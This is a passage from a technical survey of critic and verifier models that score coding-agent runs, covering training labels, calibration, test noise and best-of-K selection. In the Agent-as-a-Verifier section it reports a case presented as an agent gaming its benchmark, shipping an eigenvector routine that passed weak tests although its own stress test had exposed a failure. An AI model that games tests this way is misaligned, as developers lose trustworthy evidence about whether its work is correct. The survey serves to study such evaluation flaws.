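| More precision | 0.5 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 80% |

The last column can be calculated from the others. In the second version, if a run has probability p of success, the average reward is 0.8p − 0.5(1 − p) for GOOD and 1 − p for BAD. GOOD has the higher average reward when p is above about 0.65.

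Under the third set of rewards, the share of GOOD verdicts no longer estimates a run's chance of success. A critic that correctly puts that chance at 70% should answer BAD all ten times, for a score of zero. In some of Nebius' examples, the strict critic gave zero to every attempt at a task, including a correct one.

In one example, a user had complained that Sphinx, a program that generates documentation, documented every function in a module whose list of public names was empty. The agent added a check that returns nothing when the list is empty, and its patch passed the tests. A lenient critic noted that the agent's own output didn't clearly show the fix working, but accepted the agent's claim that it worked and answered GOOD. The strict critic objected that the agent had put the check in code that also handles classes, where it could cause problems. A human reviewer might well have made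 the same objection, but the strict critic gave a score of zero to a run that counted as a success. Its reasoning also included a garbled version of a Sphinx function, which shows that written reasoning can contain invented evidence even though it makes a verdict easier to inspect.

Each line of reasoning was about 600 tokens long. Nebius therefore describes the amount of computation as comparable to that of a one-pass critic, since most of it goes into reading the run. For ten verdicts, this holds only if the software reads the run once and reuses the result. Writing the reasoning also adds delay, even if the model writes all ten lines in parallel. On the timings in the previous section, a 70-billion-parameter model would take about 8 seconds to write 600 tokens, so a model half that size would take perhaps 4 seconds.

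The best reasoning critic was better at choosing among ten attempts than a critic that predicted a score in one reading. It also did better on runs from unfamiliar agents and scaffolds, though only slightly when the unfamiliar agent was strong. The main test used just 50 tasks, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

### Simulating the tests

*SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses the critic's reasoning for a more specific purpose, to predict what would happen if someone ran the project's tests on the agent's patch. The critic, called SWR, reads the issue, the patch and the tests, reasons about them, and writes a simulated test report. It then outputs 1 if every required test passes in the report and 0 if any fails. The score is the average of three such outputs, so it can only be 0, ⅓, ⅔ or 1, and with eight attempts at a task, some must tie.

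With the same 4,000 training examples, SWR predicted the real outcome 57.8% of the time without reasoning and 71.2% with it. The fully trained 32-billion-parameter version reached 75.4%. Its precision and recall imply that about 55% of the test runs succeeded, so always predicting a pass would have been right about 55% of the time. If the smaller experiment used the same test runs, the version without reasoning did only slightly better than that.

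SWE-World also includes a model that predicts the output of individual commands while the agent works. Reasoning in this model raised the agent's success rate by only 0.8 points, which was not worth the extra delay, according to the paper. The agent can often recover from a slightly wrong error message, but one misread test can reverse the final verdict.

SWR has a much easier task than the other critics in this section, because its input includes the hidden tests and the developers' own fix. Its results in choosing among attempts are not comparable with those of a critic that sees only the run. Even with this input, it was wrong about a quarter of the time. It can replace the environment needed to run tests, but it can't grade a patch for a bug that nobody has fixed yet. Training added little accuracy over prompting a capable model. GLM-4.7, a general-purpose model given the same kind of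 input, reached 76.8%, above the 32-billion-parameter SWR and just below a 72-billion-parameter version at 77.0%.

### Looking outside the run

Yangel and Polezhaev examined cases in which their strict critic was confident and wrong. In one, the agent had to make an argument optional in a function of the web framework Django. It did so and tested the change successfully. But a wrapper around this function in another file needed the same change, and the project's tests called the wrapper. The agent never searched for the wrapper, so nothing in the run revealed the problem. More reasoning about the same text could at most have led the critic to suspect that the agent had searched too little.

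A critic can use tools to check a solution before scoring it. In *AgentV-RL*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to examine solutions over several rounds, with a Python interpreter for calculations. The model goes through each solution twice. Working forwards, it splits the solution into steps and checks that each one follows from the last. Working backwards, it starts from the answer and checks that the answer satisfies every condition in the problem. Each direction ends in True or False, and the score comes from the probability of True. This works like scoring with a yes/no token, except that the model can use the results of its own checks when it answers.

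An ordinary one-round verification used 2,560 tokens and took 119 seconds, with 128 verifications sharing one GPU. The two-way version used 8,349 tokens and took 323 seconds, while either direction alone took about 160 seconds. When the verifier chose among 128 answers to each of 500 maths problems, it picked a correct answer 79.0% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a reasoning model of the same size without the procedure.

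The interpreter accounted for only part of the improvement. The verifier called it just 1.6 times per solution on average, and a version with no tools also beat the original model. Zhang and colleagues tested mainly on mathematics, where the problem and the solution usually contain everything that needs checking. A critic for coding agents would have needed access to the repository to find the Django wrapper.

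### What one number hides

A score may separate runs very little, however it is computed. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined scores from LLM-as-a-Verifier, a prompted judge rather than a trained critic, for runs from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks. It looked at the 36 tasks whose five recorded runs included both successes and failures. Of the 180 scores, 139 lay between 0.45 and 0.55. The median gap between the two highest scores for a task was 0.049, and in 14 tasks the gap was below 0.02. This gap is the margin by which one run is chosen over the next for submission. It does not measure the difference between good and bad runs, because the top two may both be successes or both be failures.

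A narrow range of scores is a problem only when scoring is noisy, because picking a run depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose that repeated scoring of the same run gives results with a standard deviation of 0.03, an invented but modest figure. The critic will then rank two runs in the wrong order about one time in eight if their true scores differ by 0.049, and about one time in three if they differ by 0.02.

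A trained critic may spread its scores more widely, but even a clear score can rest on weak evidence. GPT-4.1's fix to scikit-rf, described at the start, might get 0.7 because small, tidy patches usually work, even though the agent never reproduced the bug. Another run might get 0.7 because the agent reproduced and fixed the bug but left one test failing. The developer sees the same score in both cases, although the first patch needs a test and the second needs someone to look into the failure.

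Neither good calibration nor agreement among verdicts solves this problem. A critic that gave every run the agent's average success rate would be perfectly calibrated but would provide no information about any particular run. A hundred verdicts from Nebius' critic on the Django run would all have relied on the same incomplete record.

Agent-as-a-Verifier replaces the number with a list of checks and their results, which the paper calls a certificate. It needs no special training and uses a general-purpose model in several separate roles:

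1. One role turns the run into a list of claims before any checking begins.
2. Another works out the requirements from the task description and basic information about the starting files. It can't see the agent's account, so the agent can't narrow the task to whatever it happened to do.
3. A reviewer looks for requirements that are missing or too strict.
4. Other roles propose a check for each requirement, run it in a copy of the finished environment, and audit the result.
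5. Ordinary software combines the results into one of five verdicts, from "verified" down to "refuted". A check that crashes never counts as a pass, and the agent's own record is not enough to verify the final result.

With the same underlying model, GPT-5.6 Luna, this procedure ranked a successful run first in 30 of the 36 tasks, compared with 24 for the older LLM-as-a-Verifier. The best published setup of LLM-as-a-Verifier, which uses a different model, reached about 28. The figure of 30 may be too high because a task counts as solved if any run tied for first place succeeded, whereas a developer has to choose one run to submit. Some ties remain even though the procedure uses the results of individual checks to order runs with the same verdict.

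Certifying a run takes tens of minutes, while LLM-as-a-Verifier takes seconds per comparison. Generating a run takes about three minutes, according to the paper, so certifying it can take several times as long as generating it. Sun, Chen and colleagues also ran the checks while an agent was working and reported any failures to it. The agent then solved 73 of 87 Terminal-Bench tasks, up from 63, but took roughly ten times as long.

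The extra time can uncover faults that the benchmark misses. In one task, the agent had to write a faster routine for finding a matrix's largest eigenvalue and the matching eigenvector. The benchmark tests correctness on only one random matrix of each size, and the agent's code passed. Agent-as-a-Verifier tried 4,083 inputs and found a two-by-two matrix with some very large entries for which the code returned a wrong eigenvector. The paper presents this as an agent gaming its benchmark, although it could also be an ordinary rounding bug. The agent's own stress test had shown a similar failure, but the agent left the code unchanged.

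Such evidence failed in three ways across the six tasks that the procedure got wrong. In two tasks, the procedure accepted a failed run because its checks relied on files the agent had produced, such as a database that the agent had repaired incorrectly. In two others, it rejected the only successful run because it read an instruction too literally. One of these runs had imported a standard Python module that the task didn't list. In the last two, it couldn't carry out the decisive checks, in one case because the sandbox couldn't run the image-segmentation model they required. All six errors are visible in the certificates, so a developer can find the faulty check by reading them.

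## Where the training labels come from

For coding agents, training labels usually come from unit tests. Real users' work rarely comes with tests for the requested change, so training a critic for that work requires other evidence, such as whether a project accepted the agent's code.

### A hundred thousand runs labelled by tests

*SWE-RM* used Qwen3-Coder-Max, the smaller Qwen3-Coder-Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 to attempt coding tasks from about 170 repositories. Software then ran the tests that a correct fix should turn from failing to passing, and a run counted as a success if they passed. The models produced more than 400,000 runs, but only about 100,000 were usable. Some of the rest were incomplete or contained malformed tool calls, and many were failures, which were much more common than successes. Earlier critics had far less training data. SWE-Gym's verifier, for example, used 2,636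 runs from 11 repositories.

Labels from tests are cheap only for a developer who already has the runs. Training on the 100,000 runs took about 20 hours on four H100 nodes. With the usual eight GPUs per node, that is 640 GPU-hours, or about $1,300 at $2 an hour. Producing the runs must have cost much more, since 400,000 runs would cost $40,000 even at a hypothetical 10 cents each.

*SWE-RM* reports an expected calibration error of 0.481 for a critic trained on 500 runs and 0.067 for one trained on 100,000. Between those sizes, the error rose from 0.158 with 2,000 runs to 0.232 with 5,000, so small differences between training recipes may be due to chance.

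Critics trained on more than 20,000 runs generally chose better as the number of attempts, K, increased, but those trained on fewer than 5,000 could choose worse. Extra attempts make it more likely that at least one run succeeds, but also that the critic scores a failed run above every successful one. Suppose half of an agent's runs fail and the critic makes this mistake on 2% of failed runs. It would then choose a failed run about 4% of the time with 4 attempts, two of them failures, and 28% of the time with 32 attempts, 16 of them failures. Going from 25,000 training runs to 100,000 improved selection only slightly but halved the calibration error.

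### The mix of runs

In another experiment, the researchers kept the amount of data fixed and varied the ratio of successes to failures. These are the results when the critic scored 32 attempts per task by Qwen3-Coder-Max:

| Successes : failures | Share of successes in training | AUC | Calibration error | Success rate of selected runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 67% | 0.755 | 0.121 | 71.0% |
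| 1:1 | 50% | 0.734 | 0.157 | 70.2% |
| 1:2 | 33% | 0.736 | 0.371 | 69.4% |
| 1:4 | 20% | 0.742 | 0.299 | 71.8% |
| 1:8 | 11% | 0.738 | 0.541 | 70.6% |

*SWE-RM* settled on a 2:1 ratio of successes to failures, which was also best on all three measures with Qwen3-Coder-Flash. There were too few successes to test a higher ratio. The ratio has little effect on selection, where the best result, at 1:4, is only 2.4 points above the worst, or 12 tasks in 500.

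The ratio has a much larger effect on calibration, probably because of the agent's success rate. Qwen3-Coder-Max solves 67% of these tasks in a single attempt. When a critic is trained on eight failures for every success, only 11% of its training examples are successes, so its scores are far too low for this agent. The difference between 67% and 11% is 0.56, close to the measured error of 0.541. The 2:1 ratio happens to match this agent's success rate and may be a poor choice for an agent that solves one task in five.

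A developer can correct for this after training by multiplying the odds implied by each score. If the ratio of successes to failures was 1 to 8 in training but is 2 to 1 in use, the odds of success are 16 times higher. A score of 0.2 means odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying by 16 gives 4 to 1, or a score of 0.8. The correction leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so AUC and selection stay the same. It assumes that successes and failures each look the same in training and in use, and that the developer knows roughly how often the agent succeeds.

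The critic also has to score runs from different agents. The researchers compared training it on the agent's own runs, on Claude Sonnet 4's runs, and on a mixture. The mixture gave the highest AUC for both Qwen agents, at 0.804 for Flash and 0.751 for Max, about 0.02 above the alternatives. For Max, though, the critic trained on the mixture was slightly worse at selecting runs than either alternative (70.2%, against 71.0% and 70.6%). Mixing is still a sensible default for a critic that will score several agents, but the evidence for it is modest.

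The case for combining task collections is even weaker. For both agents, a critic trained only on SWE-rebench tasks had a higher AUC than one trained on three collections, although adding the other two slightly reduced calibration error. The main benefit of the extra collections may be that they supply more runs.

Two early critics, each trained on 20,000 runs, differed in all these respects. One used a 2:1 ratio and runs from several agents and collections, and its AUC was 0.764. The other used a 1:4 ratio and only Claude's runs on SWE-rebench, and its AUC was 0.669. The gap is far larger than the separate experiments would predict. The factors may reinforce one another, or results may vary a lot between training runs, and *SWE-RM* doesn't establish which explanation is right.

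### When the tests are wrong

Faulty tests can mislabel runs, for example by rejecting good patches. In a SymPy task that OpenAI examined, the issue describes one bug in a function that finds modular roots, but the tests check fixes for three bugs. Models often fixed the described bug but failed the tests.

Other tests accept bad patches. *SWE-ABS* (2026) distinguishes tests that never run the changed code from tests that run it but accept behaviour that is only superficially right. *UTBoost* (2025) added tests to 26 tasks from SWE-bench Verified whose original tests were inadequate. Of 584 agent patches that had passed the original tests, 92 (15.7%) were wrong. That rate applies only to the 26 tasks with inadequate tests.

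To remove unfair tests, *SWE-RM* discarded every task that no run had solved. This filter also removes fair but very hard tasks, and it keeps an unfair task if even one run passes. That run may have passed for a bad reason. For example, the tests for one Django task require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter from Django's release notes while solving the task. A critic trained on such runs would learn to prefer patches that match the official fix over others that work just as well.

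*SWE-RM* argues that a large and varied dataset lets a critic learn the real signal despite noisy labels. This is reasonable if the errors are random. Suppose tests reject 10% of good patches and accept 10% of bad ones, regardless of what the patches look like. A run with probability p of being correct then passes with probability 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p), or 0.1 + 0.8p. A critic that learns this perfectly will only give scores between 0.1 and 0.9, but it will still rank the runs correctly. More data doesn't help if the errors follow a pattern. If tests regularly demand more than the issue asks for, the critic will learn to mark down patches that do only what was asked.

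Careful curation has not eliminated faulty tests. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro in July 2026, after an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, some because their tests are too strict and others because their tests check too little. Training collections built automatically, without human review, are unlikely to be cleaner.

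Even a correct test checks only part of what maintainers want from a patch. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 agent patches, without telling them whether a person or an AI had written each one. They would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, sometimes for poor style and sometimes because the patch didn't work or broke other code. This estimate is adjusted for the maintainers' strictness, since they accepted only 68% of 47 human patches that the projects had merged. The agents date from 2024 and 2025 and had no chance to revise their work, so newer agents that respond to feedback might do better.

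### Cutting real sessions into segments

To learn from real use, Wang and colleagues collected 38,241 conversations between users and OpenHands. A conversation rarely has one clear outcome, since a user may ask for a feature, request a correction, change the plan, and then ask the agent to submit the result. The researchers therefore divided the conversations into segments (the "stretches of work" in earlier sections), about four per conversation.

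The outcome usually belongs to a pull request, a proposal to add a set of changes to a project. A pull request consists of commits, which are saved batches of changes, and software has to work out which segment produced each commit:

1. It sorts the logged model calls by time and starts a new episode where the message history no longer matches or the agent's tools change.
2. It ends a segment where the agent calls its "finish" tool.
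3. It searches the tool outputs for evidence that the agent created a commit, such as the message Git prints after saving one. A mere mention of a commit doesn't count.
4. It matches the commit's identifier to those in the pull request. If the evidence is ambiguous, the segment gets no survival label.

This caution reduces the number of wrong labels, but it also means the labelled segments aren't a random sample. They come from sessions in which the agent visibly saved its work to a pull request. The training data has no outcomes for sessions in which the user copied code out by hand, asked a question or gave up.

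### Merges and surviving code

The simplest outcome is whether the project merged the pull request. Every segment linked to a merged request then counts as a success, even if a later segment replaced its code or a user fixed its mistakes before the merge.

Code survival gives each segment credit for its own lines:

survival = lines from the segment's commits that appear in the final merged change / all lines those commits added or modified

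Suppose a segment produced two commits. The first added 80 lines, of which 60 are in the merged version, and the second added 20, of which 12 remain. Survival is (60 + 12) / (80 + 20), or 0.72. Large commits count for more than small ones because the formula adds up the lines before dividing.

The critic can learn to predict the fraction itself (0.72 here), whether at least half the lines survived (here a success), or whether every line survived (here a failure). The critic trained to predict whether every line survived had the highest AUC.

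Under that rule, a minor edit can turn a success into a failure. The software identifies a line by its file, its normalised text, and the kind of change. If a reviewer renames a variable or moves a function to another file, the old lines probably count as lost even though the agent's solution is still there. The strict rule might still work well if an untouched segment is a clear sign that the reviewer was satisfied, while partial survival could have many causes.

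### Twenty-four answers for every segment

Across the training and test data, only 4% of segments have a survival label and 6% have a merge label. In the training data alone, under 3% of segments have a survival label (4,266 of 150,290).

The remaining labels come from the rubric. To write it, Wang and colleagues asked o3 and Claude Opus 4 to find behaviour that distinguished successful from unsuccessful work. Experts then merged overlapping questions, split broad ones and refined the definitions until they had a final list of 24 questions. o3 answered these for every segment, with instructions to cite specific evidence for each fault and to answer "no" when unsure. It was not given information about whether the project merged the code or how much of it survived.

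o3 did see the user's next message, if there was one. Without it, o3 could not have answered the questions about complaints, corrections and requests to undo the work. The critic's input stops when the agent finishes, so the critic has to predict the user's reaction from the agent's work alone. This is useful practice, because in deployment it also has to give its score before the user replies.

Joint training combines the two kinds of label. In outline, the penalty for each segment is

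loss = error on the rubric answers + m × error on the outcome

where m is 1 if the segment has an outcome label and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the rubric answers teach the model to detect that an agent ignored a failing test. It can then use the same internal features to predict survival, even though few of the examples that taught it those features had survival labels.

Wang and colleagues also added 4,238 benchmark runs from SWE-Gym to the training data, so their "real-world" critic was trained on a mixture of real-world and benchmark runs. Tests had labelled all of the SWE-Gym runs. If those labels were used in the usual way, they made up about half of the success labels for the survival critic.

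### From benchmarks to real use

The AUCs on held-out segments from real users were as follows:

| Training labels | AUC for merges | AUC for survival |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark runs only | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Merge | 0.64 | – |
| Merge and rubric | 0.58 | – |
| Survival | – | 0.65 |
| Survival and rubric, every line must survive | – | 0.69 |
| Survival and rubric, half the lines must survive | – | 0.54 |
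| Survival and rubric, predicting the fraction | – | 0.51 |

The benchmark-only critic predicted success for nearly every segment. About 75% of its merge predictions were right, but only because projects had merged about 75% of the segments.

Wang and colleagues conclude that passing unit tests is a poor guide to real outcomes, but their critic's failure on real sessions could come from too little data as well as from the wrong kind. The critic was trained on only 4,238 SWE-Gym runs, and *SWE-RM* found that fewer than 5,000 runs can be too few even for selection on benchmark tasks. The critic also did poorly on SWE-bench, where its AUC was 0.59 and its choices were worse than random. A fairer test would train a critic on 100,000 test-labelled runs and try it on real sessions. That critic might still fail, since benchmark runs contain a single request and no user who changes the plan.

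Wang and colleagues also prefer survival to merges as a training signal, partly because the survival critic had the higher AUC, 0.69 against 0.58. But the table has blank cells because each critic predicted only its own target, on a different set of segments, so survival may just be easier to predict. Without the rubric, the two were almost equal at 0.65 and 0.64. On the same SWE-bench runs, the merge critic with the rubric had a slightly higher AUC than the survival critic, 0.64 against 0.62. There are good reasons to prefer survival, above all that it gives each segment its own label, but these AUCs don't establish that it works better.

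The rubric lowered the merge critic's AUC by 0.06 and raised the survival critic's by 0.04, but these effects are just as uncertain. By a standard approximation, each AUC has a standard error of about 0.016 if all the segments are independent. But the test segments came from only 386 conversations, and segments from the same pull request share a merge label. If each conversation counts as one observation, the standard error is about 0.03, and neither change is clearly distinguishable from chance.

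The drop from 0.69 to 0.54 is too large to dismiss in this way, and it is odd because the two rules give most segments the same label. They differ only on segments where at least half the lines survived but not all. At least 3,673 segments, more than two thirds of those with a survival label, had a survival of exactly 1, which is a success under both rules. A critic that loses nearly all its accuracy when a minority of its labels change may also be sensitive to other details of its training. The 0.69 is probably a little too high as well, because it is the best result from several versions tested on the same data.

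For real users' work, an AUC of 0.69 is enough to decide which segments a person should look at first, but not to accept or reject work automatically.

### Faults that do not predict failure

Wang and colleagues also checked whether the faults that o3 flagged went along with failure. For each fault, they compared the success rate of segments that had it with the rate of those that didn't. The differences, in percentage points, were very different on benchmarks and in real use:

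| Fault flagged by o3 | SWE-bench | SWE-Gym | Real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete implementation | −21 | −21 | +1 |
| Too little testing | −21 | −14 | −1 |
| Too little debugging | −18 | −15 | +2 |
| Misunderstood the request | −25 | −16 | −5 |
| Repeated a failed action | −20 | −19 | +6 |
| Added unrequested features | −2 | −5 | +4 |

On the benchmarks, unfinished or untested work usually fails. In real use, the first three faults had almost no relation to the outcome, and agents that got stuck in loops did slightly better than the others.

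Loops are unlikely to help. Real users can respond to a fault, but a benchmark run ends with whatever the agent has produced. If an agent leaves a feature half finished, the user can ask for the rest, and the project may later merge all of it. The unfinished segment then gets a success label. Loops may also be more common in large tasks that users care enough about to finish. These explanations are guesses, but they fit the way merge labels work. o3 may also judge long, messy conversations less accurately than benchmark runs, which would weaken any link.

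The clearest warning sign in real use was a user's request to remove or undo the agent's work, which lowered success by 13 points. This only weakly supports the rubric, because code that a user asks the agent to remove is less likely to survive anyway, and a 13-point drop is, if anything, surprisingly small.

These results show a limit to what joint training can do for real users' work. The rubric teaches the critic to notice skipped tests and unfinished code, which is useful on benchmarks, but these faults barely affect whether code is merged. This might explain why the rubric lowered the merge critic's AUC, if the drop is real. Testing may still matter to users, because a merge label doesn't record the time someone spent repairing untested code.

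### What merges and survival measure

Projects leave agents' pull requests unmerged for many reasons besides bad code. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) examined 353 rejected requests from widely used open-source projects. They found clear evidence that the agent had failed in only 35.7%. Another 31.2% were closed for workflow reasons, such as duplicating other work, and 33.1% had no visible reason for being closed. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), 38% of 600 rejected requests had received no meaningful human attention, and only 22% had failed because of problems with the code.

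A critic trained on such labels could learn which projects' maintainers ignore pull requests, and might then give a low score to a good patch for one of those projects. OpenHands users direct the agent themselves and may be more willing to merge the result, so their labels could be more accurate than these figures suggest.

A merge is more informative than a rejection, but it doesn't mean the agent succeeded alone. Among 364 merged requests, Peralta and colleagues found 28 in which a reviewer added commits before the merge and another 28 in which the agent revised its work after feedback. Reviewers took part in 29 of 49 merged requests from GitHub's Copilot but in only one of 167 from OpenAI's Codex. If merge labels from both agents went into one training set, work labeled a success would often have involved a reviewer's help for Copilot but rarely for Codex.

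Survival handles the reviewer's corrections better, because rewritten lines count against the segment. But a bug that nobody notices also survives, and correct code may be rewritten because the reviewer prefers a different style. Survival measures what reviewers chose to keep, so a critic trained on it learns their blind spots along with their judgement. The formula also needs a merged version to compare with, which rejected pull requests don't have. If the developer leaves them out of the survival data, the critic never learns from them.

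Wang and colleagues count only up to the merge, but many bugs are found later. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) reviews studies that follow code after it enters a project. One of these, by Xia and Miller, suggests that code can stay in place and still need repair. Agents' lines disappeared at about the same rate as human lines, but the rate of changes that fixed defects was 49% higher for agents' code.

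A developer who labeled code by whether it survived six months, rather than whether it survived at merge, would have to make many analysis choices, each of which could change the labels. When Rahman and colleagues applied Xia and Miller's design to their own data, the result about bug fixes depended on how they classified the purpose of each change. They also ran 22 comparisons across repositories for the autonomous agent Devin. When they treated every line as independent evidence, developers changed Devin's code sooner than human code in 15 of the comparisons. Only three still showed this after the researchers allowed for lines in the same repository tending to change together.

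### What the annotations measure

Almost everything the critic learns about the rubric comes from o3. If o3 regularly mislabels sensible changes of plan as disobedience, the critic will learn the same error, and its agreement with o3 will go up.

The label for failing to follow an instruction looks doubtful. o3 applied it to 40% of the test segments, yet on the benchmarks this fault lowered the success rate by only 4 to 6 points, compared with 14 to 21 points for too little testing. Someone would have to read the segments to tell whether o3 is counting trivial breaches, such as an extra file or a skipped step in a long prompt, or agents really disobey that often, mostly in ways that the benchmark tests don't check.

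Having people check a sample of o3's answers would be affordable. Rahman and colleagues had people label the purpose of 618 code changes and compared their labels with those of three language models. They measured agreement by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The models scored between 0.69 and 0.72, about the same as two people compared with each other, while simple keyword rules scored 0.38. Classifying one change is easier than judging 38,000 tokens of agent work, so o3 might do considerably worse on the rubric. With a few hundred human answers per question, the developer could find out which questions o3 answers reliably and drop the others before training the critic.

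## Choosing the best of several attempts

An agent that solves a task on one attempt may fail on the next, because the model's output is partly random and a different early step can lead to a different patch. In best-of-K selection, the developer takes advantage of this variation by running the agent K times on the same task, each time in a fresh copy of the repository. The critic scores every run, and the developer submits the patch from the highest-scoring one.

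The baseline is the success rate of a single attempt, which picking among the K runs at random would match on average. A critic must beat this baseline to be useful, and can fall below it if it often prefers failed runs to successful ones. The upper limit is the share of tasks on which at least one of the K attempts succeeds, usually written pass@K, because a critic can only choose among the patches the agent wrote.

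If an agent solves a task with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in K independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p = 0.6 and eight attempts, that is 99.9%. On a real benchmark, the share of tasks solved at least once is much lower, because tasks differ in difficulty. Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) found in *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* that SWE-Hero-32B, an open coding agent from NVIDIA, solved 60.1% of SWE-bench Verified tasks on an average attempt and 79.8% in at least one of 32. A critic can only help on tasks that the agent solved in some attempts but not all, so it makes no difference on the fifth that the agent never solved.

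Critics first became attractive for coding agents because of the gap between how many tasks an agent solves in a single attempt and how many it solves in at least one of several. In Nebius' *Leveraging training and search for better software engineering agents*, an agent running on GPT-4o solved nearly twice as many tasks in at least one of five attempts as it did in a single attempt.

Even an excellent critic could not close all of this gap. The tests for the Pylint task described earlier import a function by a name that does not appear in the issue, so an attempt passes only if the agent happens to choose that name. With 32 attempts, one may do so, but a critic would have no basis in the issue for preferring it to an equally good attempt that used another name.

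### When more attempts hurt

The success rate of the selected run can fall as K increases, even though pass@K cannot. In the previous section's example, half of all runs fail and the critic scores 2% of the failed runs above every success, so each attempt has a 1% chance of being one of these overrated failures. The chance that K attempts include at least one is 1 − 0.99^K.

Suppose the critic ranks all other runs perfectly. The selected run then succeeds whenever the pool contains no overrated failure and at least one success. Since 49% of attempts are ordinary failures, the probability of this is

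0.99^K − 0.49^K

| Attempts (K) | At least one success | At least one overrated failure | Selected run succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 1.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 75.0% | 2.0% | 74.0% |
| 4 | 93.8% | 3.9% | 90.3% |
| 6 | 98.4% | 5.9% | 92.8% |
| 8 | 99.6% | 7.7% | 91.9% |
| 16 | almost 100% | 14.9% | 85.1% |
| 32 | almost 100% | 27.5% | 72.5% |

The best number of attempts here is six. Beyond that, extra attempts hardly raise the chance that at least one succeeds, but each adds another chance that the critic will overrate a failure. Choosing the top-scoring attempt therefore favors the critic's rare large errors, and training an agent on the scores does so more strongly.

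This imaginary critic has an excellent AUC of 0.98. But AUC averages over all pairs of runs, while the choice among 32 attempts depends on the few highest scores. AUC can also mislead because it usually compares runs from different tasks. Suppose an agent solves easy tasks 90% of the time and hard ones 10% of the time, and there are equally many of each. A critic that scores every run on an easy task 0.9 and every run on a hard task 0.1 has an AUC of 0.90, but it is useless for choosing among attempts at the same task because it gives them all the same score.

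Real critics have also made worse choices when given more attempts. Wang and colleagues trained a critic only to predict code survival, without the rubric. On 148 tasks with both successful and failed runs, it picked a correct patch 68.7% of the time when choosing from four attempts and 63.6% when choosing from eight.

### SWE-RM and SWR

*SWE-RM* reports large gains from 32 attempts at each SWE-bench Verified task. It also compares its critic with older methods on the same runs, including two that rank patches by running tests written by a model:

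| Method of selection | Qwen3-Coder-Flash | Qwen3-Coder-Max |
|---|---|---|
| None (single attempt) | 51.6% | 67.0% |
| SWE-Gym's critic | 51.2% | 65.4% |
| DeepSWE's critic | 53.2% | 66.2% |
| Agentless's tests | 52.6% | 65.0% |
| DeepSWE's tests | 54.6% | 67.6% |
| SWE-RM | 62.0% | 74.6% |

Selecting attempts with SWE-RM solved 52 more tasks than a single attempt with Flash and 38 more with Max. Selecting with three of the four older methods solved fewer tasks than a single attempt with Max, even though a developer would have to pay for 32 attempts.

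SWE-Gym's critic has almost the same AUC as SWE-RM on Max's runs (0.752 against 0.768), but it selected correct patches for 46 fewer tasks. Its 32K-token context window is too short for most of Max's runs, which probably explains much of the gap. Failed runs that it scored too highly may explain some of the rest.

SWE-World, by Sun and colleagues, reports a bigger gain from fewer attempts. Its critic, SWR, predicts the result of running the tests. Choosing among eight attempts with SWR raised the success rate of the team's own 32-billion-parameter agent from 55.0% to 68.2%. Two older critics, from R2E-Gym and OpenHands, reached 59.4% and 59.6% on the same runs. R2E-Gym's critic stopped improving after about five attempts, and the OpenHands critic fluctuated from the third attempt on.

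The comparison with the older critics is unfair because only SWR is given the hidden tests and the developers' own fix. Some of its almost nine-point lead must come from this extra information, but the experiment can't separate the effect of this information from the benefit of simulating the tests.

### Combining a critic with tests

A developer without hidden tests can still run the project's existing tests and have a model write new ones. Agentless, a system for fixing software issues, has a model write tests that reproduce the reported bug, then ranks the patches by their test results. According to *SWE-RM*, this method struggles when several patches pass the same number of tests, and the new tests may be wrong. A critic rarely gives two patches the same score, but it doesn't run the code.

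R2E-Gym and DeepSWE, two projects that trained open coding agents, therefore combine the two. Suppose four patches get these invented results:

| Patch | Tests passed | Critic's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 of 5 | 0.6 |
| B | 5 of 5 | 0.8 |
| C | 4 of 5 | 0.9 |
| D | 2 of 5 | 0.3 |

C has the highest critic score, but A and B tie for first on the tests. Ranking by test results and breaking the tie by critic score selects B. To reduce the number of test runs, a developer can also use the critic to discard half of the patches before testing, as described in the section on costs.

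Tests can also remove some overrated failures. If they catch 60% of those in the earlier example, the chance that at least one remains among 32 attempts falls from 27.5% to 12.0%. This optimistically assumes that the tests and the critic make unrelated mistakes. A vague issue can mislead the agent, the model that writes the tests and the critic in the same way, so an incorrect patch can pass faulty tests and also get a high score.

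With 16 attempts, R2E-Gym's agent went from 34.4% to 49.4% and DeepSWE's from 42.2% to 59.0%, according to published results listed by Sun and colleagues. These gains are larger than SWE-RM's, but the agents were weaker and had more room to improve.

It is unclear how much of the gain comes from combining DeepSWE's two components. When *SWE-RM* applied them separately to the Qwen agents' runs, neither added more than three points. The combination may be much better than either component alone, or the components may work well only on runs like those they were built for.

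### The OpenHands result

To test the OpenHands critic, Wang and colleagues collected eight runs for each task in SWE-bench Verified, four by an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four by the same agent using Claude Opus 4.5. The critic picked a successful run 73.8% of the time, compared with 57.9% for a random choice.

These percentages cover only the 148 tasks on which some of the eight runs succeeded and others failed. All eight runs must have succeeded on about 280 of the other tasks and failed on about 72, so selection made no difference there. Leaving these tasks out is reasonable when comparing critics on the same runs, but it means the percentages can't be compared with SWE-RM's gains, which cover all 500 tasks. A table in the paper's appendix gives 77.8% for the critic and 73.2% for a random choice. The set of tasks isn't labelled, but the figures match what the other numbers imply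 for all 500. If they do cover all 500, the gain is 4.6 points, or 23 tasks. A perfect critic would have reached 85.6%, so this one achieved a little over a third of the possible improvement.

Most of even this gain may come from having two models in the pool. The paper also measured how well each critic chose among the four runs of a single model. The table gives the gain over a random choice in percentage points, again on tasks with mixed outcomes:

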